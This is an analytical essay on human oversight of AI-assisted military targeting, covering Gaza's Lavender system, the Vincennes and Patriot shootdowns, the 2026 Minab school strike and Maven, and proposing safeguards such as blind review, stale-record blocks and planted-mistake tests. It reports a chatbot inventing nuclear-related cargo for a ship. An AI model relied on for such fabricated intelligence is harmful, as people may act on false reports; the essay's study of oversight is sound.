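In Gaza, the officers' accounts suggest that most of the saved time went into producing more targets. B. said superiors shouted "Bring us more targets" at his unit. Another officer said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative. Under orders like these, a faster system doesn't give anyone more time to check each target, because another target follows each finished check. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF who supports Western armies adopting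 AI, told The Washington Post that AI was a "game-changer" for pace but he thought it was not one for quality.

Some of the speed also came from replacing a careful check with a cruder one. Before a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings, one unit had to estimate how many residents were still there by comparing the number of phones connected to a nearby mast with the number of people who normally lived in the district. The program showed green if the result was 25% or less, and the case could then go to a commander. It did not account for phones that were switched off or children without phones. A soldier in the unit said that without AI the army might have called people to ask whether they were at home, which would have been slower but more accurate. The time saved this way is of little use for deliberation because the commander has worse information.

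A War on the Rocks article argues that armies could use AI to improve oversight at high speed, for example by having a second system challenge each recommendation. It concedes that examining a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved.

How long a check can take also depends on the target. An army loses little by spending another hour checking a tunnel, which will normally still be there tomorrow, but a truck may leave. A man on Lavender's list might also stay at home only briefly, but officers could have checked whether he was a militant days before he got there. Only the check on who else was in the house had to wait until the last moment. Requiring officers to finish the first check before anyone enters a name in the tracking system would hardly slow the attack itself.

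Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America offers a different defence of speed, arguing that the faster Israel can destroy an enemy's capabilities, the sooner the war will end and the fewer people will die. This could justify shorter checks even if they let more mistakes through, but the reports on Gaza don't show whether the faster strikes shortened the war. The argument is also a weak reason to skip checks on junior militants, since officers considered some of them hardly worth a bomb.

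The supply of weapons may have limited strikes more than review time did. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that the army stopped bombing junior militants at home mainly to save munitions. CSIS thinks that American forces slowed down after the first day in Iran partly because their long-range missiles cost around $3.5 million each. Cheap drones weaken this limit, so a force with plenty of them would need an order capping strikes at the number its reviewers can properly check.

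## Three fatal errors with people in charge: Vincennes, Patriot and Minab

Limiting strikes to the number that reviewers can check helps only if the reviewers would notice a mistake. In three well-known cases, people in charge of a weapon failed to notice one. The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and American missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026. Computers supplied much of the information these people had. Official investigators publicly explained the first two cases. The Pentagon has not published its findings on Minab, so most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from anonymous officials.

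### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The captain believed he was shooting at an F-14 fighter coming to attack his ship.

The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracks aircraft by radar and controls the weapons. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the US Navy's inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only half of the common claim that the computer had the right answer and the crew ignored it. Kahn and colleagues make much the same claim. The ship's data tapes show that Aegis measured the aircraft's height correctly and that the aircraft climbed the whole time. Aegis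 also picked up its transponder code correctly. The code was in Mode III, which both airliners and military aircraft use, so it could not prove what the aircraft was.

Aegis never identified the aircraft as an airliner. The crew marked it "unknown, assumed enemy", the usual label for an unidentified aircraft coming from Iran.

A sailor then reported a Mode II code, which only military aircraft use, and linked it to an F-14. The tapes contain no such signal from the airliner. Fogarty thought the sailor had probably left his equipment set to the distance of the airport after the airliner had flown on, and had picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Some of the crew then reported that the airliner was descending towards them, although their own consoles showed it climbing. Fogarty called this "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people under stress unconsciously made the data fit what they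 expected.

The captain decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after hearing of a possible threat, while he was also directing a gun battle. Several things could have stopped him. An officer mentioned that the aircraft might be commercial. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was following the same aircraft and had concluded that it was no threat. The crew of the Vincennes sent several radio warnings and got no reply, but some went out on a military frequency that an airliner can't receive. The flight was 27 minutes late, which made it harder to find in a timetable.

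The large screens in front of the captain didn't show altitude. Somebody had to read it from a small display, compare it with an earlier reading and report the change. A correct report that the airliner was climbing might not have saved it, since a fighter can climb too, but would have removed one of the strongest signs of an attack.

Aegis gave the crew correct measurements but never a correct identification, and they drew the wrong conclusion from the measurements. Most of them probably never realised that the machine's data contradicted what they were telling each other. That makes the case a poor example of algorithm aversion, in which people know the machine's advice and reject it.

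### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at them. On the night of 22 to 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery's crew asked for identification electronically and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

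The British Ministry of Defence described several causes in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Patriot software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover many different models, and a jet coming in to land could meet them. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed without its crew noticing, and the Patriot battery lacked the codes for one of the identification modes. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew couldn't see the wider air traffic. Their training had focused on recognising general types of threat and much less on spotting false alarms.

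Unlike the sailors on the Vincennes, this crew read the screen correctly and believed it when it showed a missile. They may have taken the lack of a transponder reply as confirmation, but a friendly jet with a broken transponder wouldn't have replied either. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting could have killed the crew if the missile had been real, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence.

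On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre recounts that the screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready for a possible shot, expecting that the system would not fire without human approval (a human in the loop). But the system was in automatic mode, in which it fires unless a human stops it (a human on the loop), so it fired once the launchers were ready.

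*Patriot System Performance* (2005), a report on the whole campaign by a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the identification equipment performed poorly and that air-defence units shared too little information. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, and operators had learned to trust the software. But this war involved about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine ballistic missile attacks on areas that Patriot defended. If the software had detected all nine missiles and mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, about four of its 13 warnings, or almost a third, would have been false.

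The task force wanted operators to have more control over what the system did. That would probably have saved the F/A-18 pilot, since the officer didn't mean to fire. It is less clear that it would have saved the Tornado, because the people who shot it down already decided for themselves whether to fire, and their only evidence was the label on the screen.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, in the first hour of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The Trump administration at first tried to blame Iranian forces. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American missile that Iran does not have. On 19 May Admiral Cooper, head of Central Command, said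 that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, as Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. The administration has not formally accepted responsibility.

A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths in the Minab strike, including 123 children. The local prosecutor counted 156. UN and Iranian officials initially reported at least 168, and a UN letter in July repeated that number without presenting it as final, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

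The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but anyone with satellite pictures could see that the two had since been separated. Military Times reports that Amnesty International dates the wall between them to some time between 2013 and 2016. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that Bloomberg's analysis found walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017, and that a picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website and used social media.

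This evidence, which does not depend on anonymous officials, shows that the building was a school, that an American missile almost certainly hit it, and that public evidence of its use as a school had been available for years. It does not show why American forces attacked the school.

### A correction in the wrong database

More than two dozen current and former US officials told Bloomberg that the main military intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Analysts had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry, according to a Los Angeles Times report described in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

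Those two accounts may not be independent. The Decoder reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the database, gave its response to Bloomberg, so the Los Angeles newspaper may have been printing a Bloomberg article. If so, their agreement adds little evidence, as when two drones with the same recognition software agree. But CNN's sources agreed on the main point, saying soon after the attack that Central Command had taken the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the agency.

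Much of this problem is older than Maven. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years late, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

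The pictures that staff used were old too. The New York Times reported that they were seven years old and did not show the school. Those details are hard to reconcile, because the pictures would then date from about 2019, when the walls had been up for at least two years and the football pitch was already visible from space. Perhaps the pictures were older than reported. Or staff who expected a naval facility may not have recognised the school in them, much as the Vincennes crew mistook a climbing airliner for a descending fighter. Newer pictures would have solved the first problem but not necessarily the second.

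A different CNN report is more damaging to the commanders. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, CNN's sources said that senior officers ignored warnings that intelligence on potential targets was out of date, that they did so for "expediency", and that this led directly to the attack on the school. In Bloomberg's account, a crucial note never reached the people who needed it. Both accounts may be true, since a general warning that a record is old is much easier to ignore than a note that the building is now a school. But commanders who ignored such a warning would bear far more of the blame than commanders who never received the note.

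### A thousand targets in a few days

The people who approved the target had much more time than a Patriot crew. But officials told Bloomberg that because diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the war, staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, according to The New Indian Express.

"Days" could still have been enough for a basic check, since even a few people can look at a recent picture of each of a thousand targets in three days. Staff could also have corrected some of the records on Central Command's long-standing list before the talks failed. The rush helps explain why nobody looked again in the last week of February, but not why nobody had done so in the previous six years.

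Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, legal advisers and commanders all reviewed the proposal, according to Bloomberg's sources, and confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout. Suppose there were five reviews and each had an even chance of catching a wrong identification. If the reviewers worked from separate evidence, only about 3% of the mistakes would pass all five. If they all consulted the same database entry, all of the mistakes could pass. A lawyer can correctly answer whether it is lawful to attack a Revolutionary Guard facility without discovering that the building is no longer one.

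American doctrine includes a further, optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting for this one. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip the step on the first day of a new campaign, but that opinion is not evidence that vetting took place. Even if it did, it might have failed if the vetters looked only at MIDB and the old pictures.

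Specialists in preventing civilian harm would have been more likely to look elsewhere, because their job is to map the civilian surroundings of a target, estimate who is there and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. None of them examined the Minab site before the strike, according to the officials. Central Command's team was cut from ten people to one, and the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which supported such work across the armed forces, was also cut by about 90%.

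Even the full team would have been small for the task. Ten people working twelve hours a day for three days would have had about 22 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, while one person would have had about two. Twenty-two minutes is enough to open a map and search for the name of a neighbouring building, and two might be enough if the person did nothing else and knew what to look for. The cuts therefore removed a real chance to catch the mistake, though nobody can prove that the larger team would have caught it.

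### What staff expected of Maven

According to Bloomberg's sources, Maven included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. They also said some Central Command staff relied too much on the system and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Staff used to take hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and check whether each one served the operation's aims. With Maven, they did much of this in minutes.

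Palantir, which supplies Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence implicates the software. Both accounts can be correct. If Maven was not built to test old records against new evidence, it may have worked as designed, and any staff who expected it to find stale records were relying on a check that did not exist. That would be the kind of overtrust that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warned about.

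Palantir's reply still leaves open whether its software could have warned users about old intelligence. A programmer can make software display an image's date or leave a site unranked if nobody has confirmed its record for years. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with them. This suggests that the gap could have been closed, but it doesn't prove the company was at fault for not closing it earlier, because the Pentagon may never have asked for such functions.

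Several people with military experience reject the idea that AI caused the attack. Former military officials told Semafor that "Humans — not AI — are to blame", because people had supplied Maven with stale data. Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, had no inside knowledge but thought the missile almost certainly flew to coordinates somebody had given it, and that the main problem was how close the school was to the base. Retired general Jack Shanahan, who once ran Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said the targeting career field had declined over two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could barely find people for it in 2017.

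They are right about the origin of the mistake. No published evidence suggests that image recognition software misclassified the school as a barracks or that a language model generated a false record of a naval headquarters. American forces have also made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence staff assigned its location to a Yugoslav arms agency. Databases that should have revealed the error still listed the embassy at its old location.

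But blaming humans does not settle whether the software contributed to the error, because humans also decide how to use it. If officials have described it accurately, Maven helped staff move a thousand records, some of them wrong, into a plan within days, and gave some staff the impression that a machine had checked the records. A slower process would not by itself have corrected the school's record, but more people would have had to handle the file, and one of them might have opened a recent picture. It might also have shortened the first day's list, though a list of a hundred targets could still have included the school.

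Retired general David Petraeus said in October 2026 that he believed a human had made the final decision. Nothing published contradicts him. Bloomberg described Maven as informing decisions that people made, and did not report that it ordered or carried out the attack. But having a human make the final decision tells us very little about control, because officers can make it without learning that the site is a school.

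### The UN mission's finding

In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran concluded that it had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. The mission's members are independent experts, not UN staff. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) and Reuters both describe the crime as launching indiscriminate attacks that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. EconoTimes instead quotes the mission as finding that the United States had made a civilian object the target of an attack. The first wording appears in more accounts, including one from the UN's news service.

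The mission considered the school clearly identifiable and found no evidence of military use. It judged that the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target went beyond negligence. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that, in the mission's view, the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. People can be reckless without intending the result, so President Trump's earlier statement, in June, that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose doesn't really answer this finding.

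The mission's account of the intelligence also differs from Bloomberg's. According to the mission, American forces relied on information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not verify it properly. Bloomberg's officials described a building that had kept the wrong label for years. A planner could have had both pieces of information, and a report that a commander was in a "Revolutionary Guard facility" would have seemed more believable if the database listed one there. A recent picture of the playground could have corrected the label, but the report about the commander also needed a second source on where he was.

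"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The mission also lacked evidence from the American side. According to Shalev, it wrote to Washington three times and got no answer. Its finding about the school's appearance is therefore stronger than its finding about what American officers knew. A White House spokeswoman responded without addressing the evidence about the school. She said that the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, had "accomplished nothing for human rights", and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

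### The report that has not appeared

The Pentagon's investigation could settle much of this. It began in March under a general from outside Central Command, and investigators interviewed people involved in the strike. Central Command received findings in April. An official told CNN that the delay after that was due to the need to examine layers of mistakes going back years.

By early July, US commanders had also not ordered the third stage of damage assessment, which they almost always order straight after a notable strike. In that stage, analysts review all the available intelligence to determine what happened. In the first two stages, they answer basic questions such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. Analysts had completed those two stages within a week of the attack, and by that measure the strike had succeeded, since the missiles went where planners had sent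 them. One source said that the third stage could not run at the same time as the independent investigation. Others told CNN that Central Command had "locked down" the interviews, so officers still launching strikes on Iran couldn't learn from them.

In mid-October, officials said that the report had been nearly complete for months, and that advisers to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* adds that they had not made a final decision on the date. The Pentagon maintained that the investigation was still under way. By 23 October it had neither published the report nor announced a publication date. A defense bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give a committee the final report within 30 days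 of completing it, but the Pentagon could still delay by not declaring the report complete.

### What a better check would have needed

The three cases are often grouped together as failures of human oversight, but the people in them needed different kinds of help.

| | Vincennes | Patriot and the Tornado | Minab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the system provided | Correct height, no identification | A wrong identification | A wrong record, reportedly with a recommendation to attack |
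| What people did with it | Misread it | Believed it | Reviewed it without testing it |
| Time to decide | 3 minutes 40 seconds | About 1 minute | Days, for more than 1,000 targets |
| Evidence that could have corrected them | On their own consoles | Mostly out of reach | In satellite pictures, on the internet and in another database |
| Would waiting have helped? | Probably | Probably | Only if someone had looked for new evidence |

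More trust in the machine's measurements would have made the Vincennes crew less likely to attack, while less trust by the Patriot crew might have saved the Tornado. Training people to be more sceptical of computers, or less, would therefore have helped in one case and done harm in the other. Both crews needed to know which parts of the display were measurements and which were conclusions. A height of 12,000 feet was a measurement, while "anti-radiation missile" was a conclusion the software had drawn from a flight path.

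To find the error at Minab, somebody had to compare the database entry with the building. If the officials' account is right, the entry was clear, the plan was consistent with it and everyone who read it agreed, so the reviewers could not have found the error by studying the screen more carefully. A short delay would probably have helped both earlier crews, because the airliner would have kept climbing and the Tornado would have changed course. The long time available at Minab did little good without a check against the building, since the entry had already stayed wrong for years.

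These cases can't show how often review fails. Investigators chose them because people died, and nobody has published a matching list of attacks that an officer stopped in time. The evidence is also uneven, since Fogarty had the ship's tapes while the public has only leaks and outside evidence about Minab. The Vincennes and Patriot crews also believed a threat was seconds or minutes away, whereas the school at Minab posed no threat, and a naval building at the same spot would probably still have been there the next day.

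Major Holm's check, which uses an analyst who hasn't yet seen the software's label, would have suited this case well. An analyst given a recent picture of the site in Minab without the words "Revolutionary Guard facility" would probably have described a playground.

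## Ways to make review catch errors

An analyst who describes a picture before seeing the software's label can't copy the label. A force can set its software to hide the label and the score until the analyst has typed an answer. The proposal moves on if the two answers match, but if they differ, somebody has to get more evidence, because automatically siding with either the analyst or the software would ignore a sign that one of them may be wrong.

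The experiments on machine advice give only indirect support for this order. Both the West Point cadets and the people in the simulated drone mission answered before they saw the machine's answer, but the cadets were much better at keeping correct answers. Neither experiment had a group that saw the machine's answer first, so neither measured how much the order helps. The contrast suggests that answering first mainly helps people who can go back to the evidence, as the cadets could.

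Hiding the label may also fail because the analyst can guess it. An analyst who receives only pictures of flagged trucks will soon work out that every truck is a suspected weapons transport. Adding one ordinary truck for every two flagged ones would make guessing harder, but the analyst would have 50% more pictures to describe.

### Warnings that commanders can skip

Reviewers who look at the evidence first can still be misled if it is out of date, so they also need to see when and how each item was obtained. A reviewer who sees "naval facility, from a 2013 picture" instead of just "naval facility" has reason to ask whether the site has changed since then.

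Commanders reportedly ignored warnings of this kind before the strike on the school in Minab. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a CNN report that the platform for developing targets contained alerts about records that needed checking. Much of the intelligence behind the war's first targets was more than ten years old, so a warning on one record would hardly have stood out. Analysts hadn't had time to update everything and had started with mobile and higher-threat sites. That order makes sense if the main worry is missing the target, since a rocket launcher can move within an hour. It is worse for civilians near fixed sites, because a building may have become a school since its record was last updated.

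Instead of just marking old records, a force could block any strike that relies on one until someone has compared the record with a recent picture. The record's age has to be counted from the date of the evidence, not from the last time somebody opened the file. If each review of the Minab building had reset that age, the record would have looked current. Commanders would also need a way to override the block when an attack is imminent, perhaps by entering their name and a reason, but if they did this for most strikes, the block would be no more effective than a warning.

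### A second reviewer with other sources

Suppose one reviewer catches 80% of wrong proposals. If two such reviewers use separate evidence and their errors are independent, only 4% of wrong proposals get through. But if each relaxes because the other is also checking, and catches only half, 25% get through, which is worse than with one careful reviewer. It therefore helps to hide the first reviewer's answer from the second and to give them different questions. For example, one could check whether a targeted truck contains rockets, and the other could check who lives nearby.

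The US military had started to build a staff to answer the second question. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes the military's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, launched in 2022, which called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that its policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. Their opinion is informed, but nobody has measured the effect.

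Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that about 200 people once worked on this mission, and that officials later refilled a handful of the positions they had cut. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* reports that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 staff to nine and has hired nobody since. That is a somewhat smaller cut than the 90% in other accounts. A defence official described Maven as a "better layer of protection" for civilians. One purpose of a separate reviewer is to question what Maven shows, which Maven can't do itself, even though software can search more records than nine people can.

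A second reviewer also needs the power to delay a strike. Wes Bryant, who used to lead the centre's assessments of civilian harm, said its remaining staff had "little to no influence" on operations. A strike might go ahead without anyone reading such an office's analysis, however careful it was.

### Comparing every target with public maps

Some checks begin only after a person notices a problem. Military experts cited in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* said people usually look over the targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they send the target for a review in which computer vision compares satellite pictures for changes. It is unclear whether anyone requested that review for Minab, and nobody would have had a reason to if nobody noticed an anomaly. The comparison would be more useful if software ran it on every target.

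A program could search public maps and websites for schools, clinics and places of worship within 200 metres of a proposed target, and attach the newest satellite picture to the proposal. The school in Minab had its own website, so such a search might well have found it. This would help catch records that are wrong or out of date, but not a misidentified truck, because trucks aren't on any map.

In a city, the program would find a public building within 200 metres of almost every target, and reviewers would get used to dismissing the alerts. It could reserve its strongest warning for a public building at the target's own coordinates. Public maps are incomplete, especially in poor or war-damaged districts, so an area with no school on the map may still have one. An enemy could also add a false school to a map that anyone can edit, so when the program finds a match, it should send the target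 to a person with a recent picture of the site instead of deleting it automatically.

### Can a second AI check the first?

Central Command has adopted several of these ideas since Minab. *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), The Yeshiva World's summary of a Bloomberg article, reports that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software. Besides flagging inconsistent intelligence, Maven can now help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The command also uses more public information about civilian activity and has tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. A source in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* says Palantir's new tools look for reasons to disqualify a target, including ones human reviewers may have missed.

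Having a second AI search for reasons to disqualify a target is sensible, because the rest of the process is a search for reasons to attack. Whether this check is independent depends on what information the second AI receives.

| What the second AI receives | Mistakes it could catch | Mistakes it would probably repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The first AI's report | Gaps and contradictions | Anything false but consistent |
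| The same raw data | Mistranslations, misread pictures, invented sentences | Outdated or false records |
| Other data, such as recent pictures and public maps | Outdated records | Errors common to both sets of data |

Two models may share a weakness even when they analyze different data, for example if both were trained on pictures taken in clear weather. Using a differently trained model helps with that, but no model can detect from an old database entry alone that a school has since been built at the site.

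An incident in the spring of 2026 shows that a second AI program can add little to review. A US special operations analyst asked a chatbot about the cargo of a Chinese ship, and it wrongly reported components that could help to make a nuclear weapon. The analyst then used another AI to put the report into the standard military format, according to ČT24's *Americká armáda už masivně využívá AI. A chybuje*, a Czech summary of CNN's reporting. Analysts later went back to the original intelligence and found the report completely false. Marines were preparing to set out for the ship and fighter jets were in the air when senior officers cancelled the operation. Truthout's *Report: AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China* also quotes one of CNN's sources as saying that the mistake "almost started a war".

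The analysts caught the error by going back to the source. The report had passed through two systems, and neither added any evidence, but its correct format probably made it more convincing. Nobody had asked the second AI to check anything, so the incident doesn't prove that AI reviewers fail.

War on the Rocks suggests using AI as a "live red team" that continuously tests proposed strikes against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. This could help a commander see that a lawful strike would wreck ceasefire talks. It would be much less useful against a false identification, because a red team that accepted a school as a naval headquarters would assess the strike as an attack on a headquarters.

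At Central Command, the extra public information may therefore matter more than the extra AI. Two weaknesses remain. Maven can't correct the military's authoritative databases, so a mistake it flags could return on a later target list unless a person fixes the entry. Staff also reportedly relied on Maven to find outdated records before Minab. They now have a better reason to rely on it, but the command hasn't published how many such records it finds. Some defence officials and outside experts still think outdated intelligence could cause deadly mistakes.

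Testers could estimate how well the new software finds errors by running it on old target records whose errors investigators already know. Finding the Minab school would prove little, because the developers knew about that case when they wrote the software.

### Smaller queues and better training

None of these checks works if the reviewer has only forty seconds. Limiting the number of proposals per reviewer would allow more time for each one. If a proper check takes fourteen minutes, one person can do at most 34 in an eight-hour shift, and perhaps 25 with breaks. The software would hold each proposal until a reviewer was free to check it.

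Commanders could defeat the limit without formally breaking it by shortening the check to seven minutes and doubling the quota, or by labeling most targets urgent and sending them through a faster procedure. A safer rule would specify the steps of the check, such as watching the raw video and consulting a source outside the system, and base the quota on how long those steps take.

A limit also gives more influence to whatever orders the queue. War on the Rocks describes a "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander ever sees. If reviewers handle only the top 25 of 200 proposals, a bad ranking can fill their day with important but doubtful targets. Letting them draw a few proposals at random from the other 175 would at least show them some of what the ranking leaves out.

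Reviewers also miss errors because they don't know where to look, and training addresses this. General warnings to trust computers less can do harm, as the Vincennes case showed. Lessons about specific faults avoid this problem, and Major Holm learned from one when to call an analyst. Trainers could show reviewers real mistakes made by the system they use, including mistakes with high confidence scores, and have them find the evidence that would have exposed each one.

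The West Point results give some reason to think that such information changes behaviour, even when it is misleading. A reviewer who learns last year's list of faults may distrust software that has since improved, or trust it where an update has made it worse. Each major update should therefore come with new test results and examples. Reviewers who learn that the software fails in snow may also check too little on clear days, even though an outdated record is just as wrong in clear weather.

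### A hundred planted mistakes

A force can test whether these measures work by planting false targets in an exercise. Testers mix proposals they know to be wrong, such as a truck of onions labelled as a weapons transport, with correct ones and count how many of the false ones reviewers approve. Airports test security staff similarly, using software that adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the screener notices.

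Catching every planted mistake does not prove that reviewers never miss one. If they miss a share m of all such mistakes, and the cases are independent, the chance that they catch all n of them is:

Chance of catching all = (1 − m)ⁿ

If reviewers miss 3% of mistakes, the chance that they catch all 100 planted mistakes is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or slightly less than 5%. If they do catch all 100, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below about 3%. Statisticians approximate this limit as 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of planted mistakes, which works well unless n is small.

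| Planted mistakes, all caught | Miss rate is below, with 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If reviewers miss one of the 100, the upper limit on their miss rate rises to about 4.7%. These limits apply only to the kind of mistake tested. Reviewers who catch 100 mislabelled trucks may still approve an attack on a school whose database entry is out of date. If testers divide the 100 equally among five kinds of mistake, each kind has only 20 cases, and a perfect score on any one kind is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 14%.

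The planted mistakes also have to be as rare and as plausible as real ones. Reviewers who know that half the proposals are false will check them far more carefully than they would at three in the morning after two hundred correct ones. If 5% of proposals are false, a test with 100 false proposals needs 2,000 in total. At fourteen minutes each, reviewing them takes about 467 hours, or 23 hours for each of 20 reviewers. A large headquarters can spare that time, but the test measures the group as a whole and could miss one very careless reviewer.

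Testers must also count wrongly rejected targets, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch all 100 mistakes. They should normally run the test in exercises, because Maven sends out firing orders automatically after an approval. In live operations, a planted target could get someone killed if the software meant to intercept it failed.

Without such a test, commanders may point to how rarely their officers reject a proposal, as if that showed the software was good and the review was working. The rejection rate can't show either, because it mixes the two:

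Rejection rate = share wrong × share of those caught + share right × share of those refused

The rejection rate doesn't show how well officers catch errors. For example, two headquarters might each receive 1,000 proposals and reject 10. In one, the software made 10 mistakes and the officers caught all of them. In the other, it made 100 mistakes, and the officers caught 10 and approved the other 90. A high rejection rate doesn't prove that review works either, since the officers may be rejecting correct proposals. Testers can measure the review separately from the software by planting mistakes, because they know the right answers.

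### Logs that somebody reads

Exercises can't reproduce every mistake of a real war, so investigators also need to be able to reconstruct real decisions. Fogarty needed the data recorded by the Vincennes to establish that the Iranian airliner had been climbing. War on the Rocks describes how the review of the mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021 reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. It warns that armies can't learn from errors this way if nobody can follow how an AI system arrived at a target.

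A useful log would keep the raw data as it was at the time, the version of each model, and exactly what the reviewer's screen showed. It would also record which files the reviewer opened, whether they answered before seeing the label, and the reason they gave for approving. For an AI agent, investigators would need the full list of its searches to see that it never looked up the dates of the vegetable market. But a log can't show what a reviewer was thinking. A reviewer who had a video open for ten minutes may have studied it or taken a break, and officers who know the software times them may leave files open on purpose.

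Logs prevent further mistakes only if somebody is free to examine them and act on what they find. The Pentagon has not published its findings on Minab, and The New Republic reports that the remaining staff of the civilian protection centre may not investigate such incidents. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, points out that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians.

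Auditors can look for errors before a disaster exposes them. The same commentary says that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Auditors could draw 300 of these at random and check each against evidence that the original reviewers did not use. If they found no wrong targets, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the strikes, or about 135, hit a wrong target. This would be far more informative than a count of approvals.

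### When delay kills

The military objection to all these safeguards is that slow decisions can also lead to deaths. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports Admiral Cooper's statement that AI helps American leaders make the right decisions "faster than the enemy". On 1 March 2026, the day after the war began, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. Commanders facing such attacks have good reason to want launchers destroyed quickly.

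The Kuwait attack is still weak evidence against careful review. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that the drone went undetected, and that survivors complained of poor fortifications and a lack of defences against drones. Nobody in the published details blames an officer for taking too long to approve a strike.

A rough calculation shows when a check is worth the delay. Suppose 5% of the trucks proposed as targets are harmless, a mistaken strike kills four civilians, and a check catches 80% of the mistakes. Each check then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.80 × 4 = 0.16 civilian lives. Suppose 10% of the real rocket trucks escape during the check. Since 95% of the proposed targets are real rocket trucks, each check lets an average of 0.095 of them escape. The check saves lives overall if an escaped truck later kills fewer than about 1.7 people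 on average (0.16 ÷ 0.095). If only 1% of the proposals were wrong, that figure would fall to about 0.3, and the commander would have a much stronger case for firing at once.

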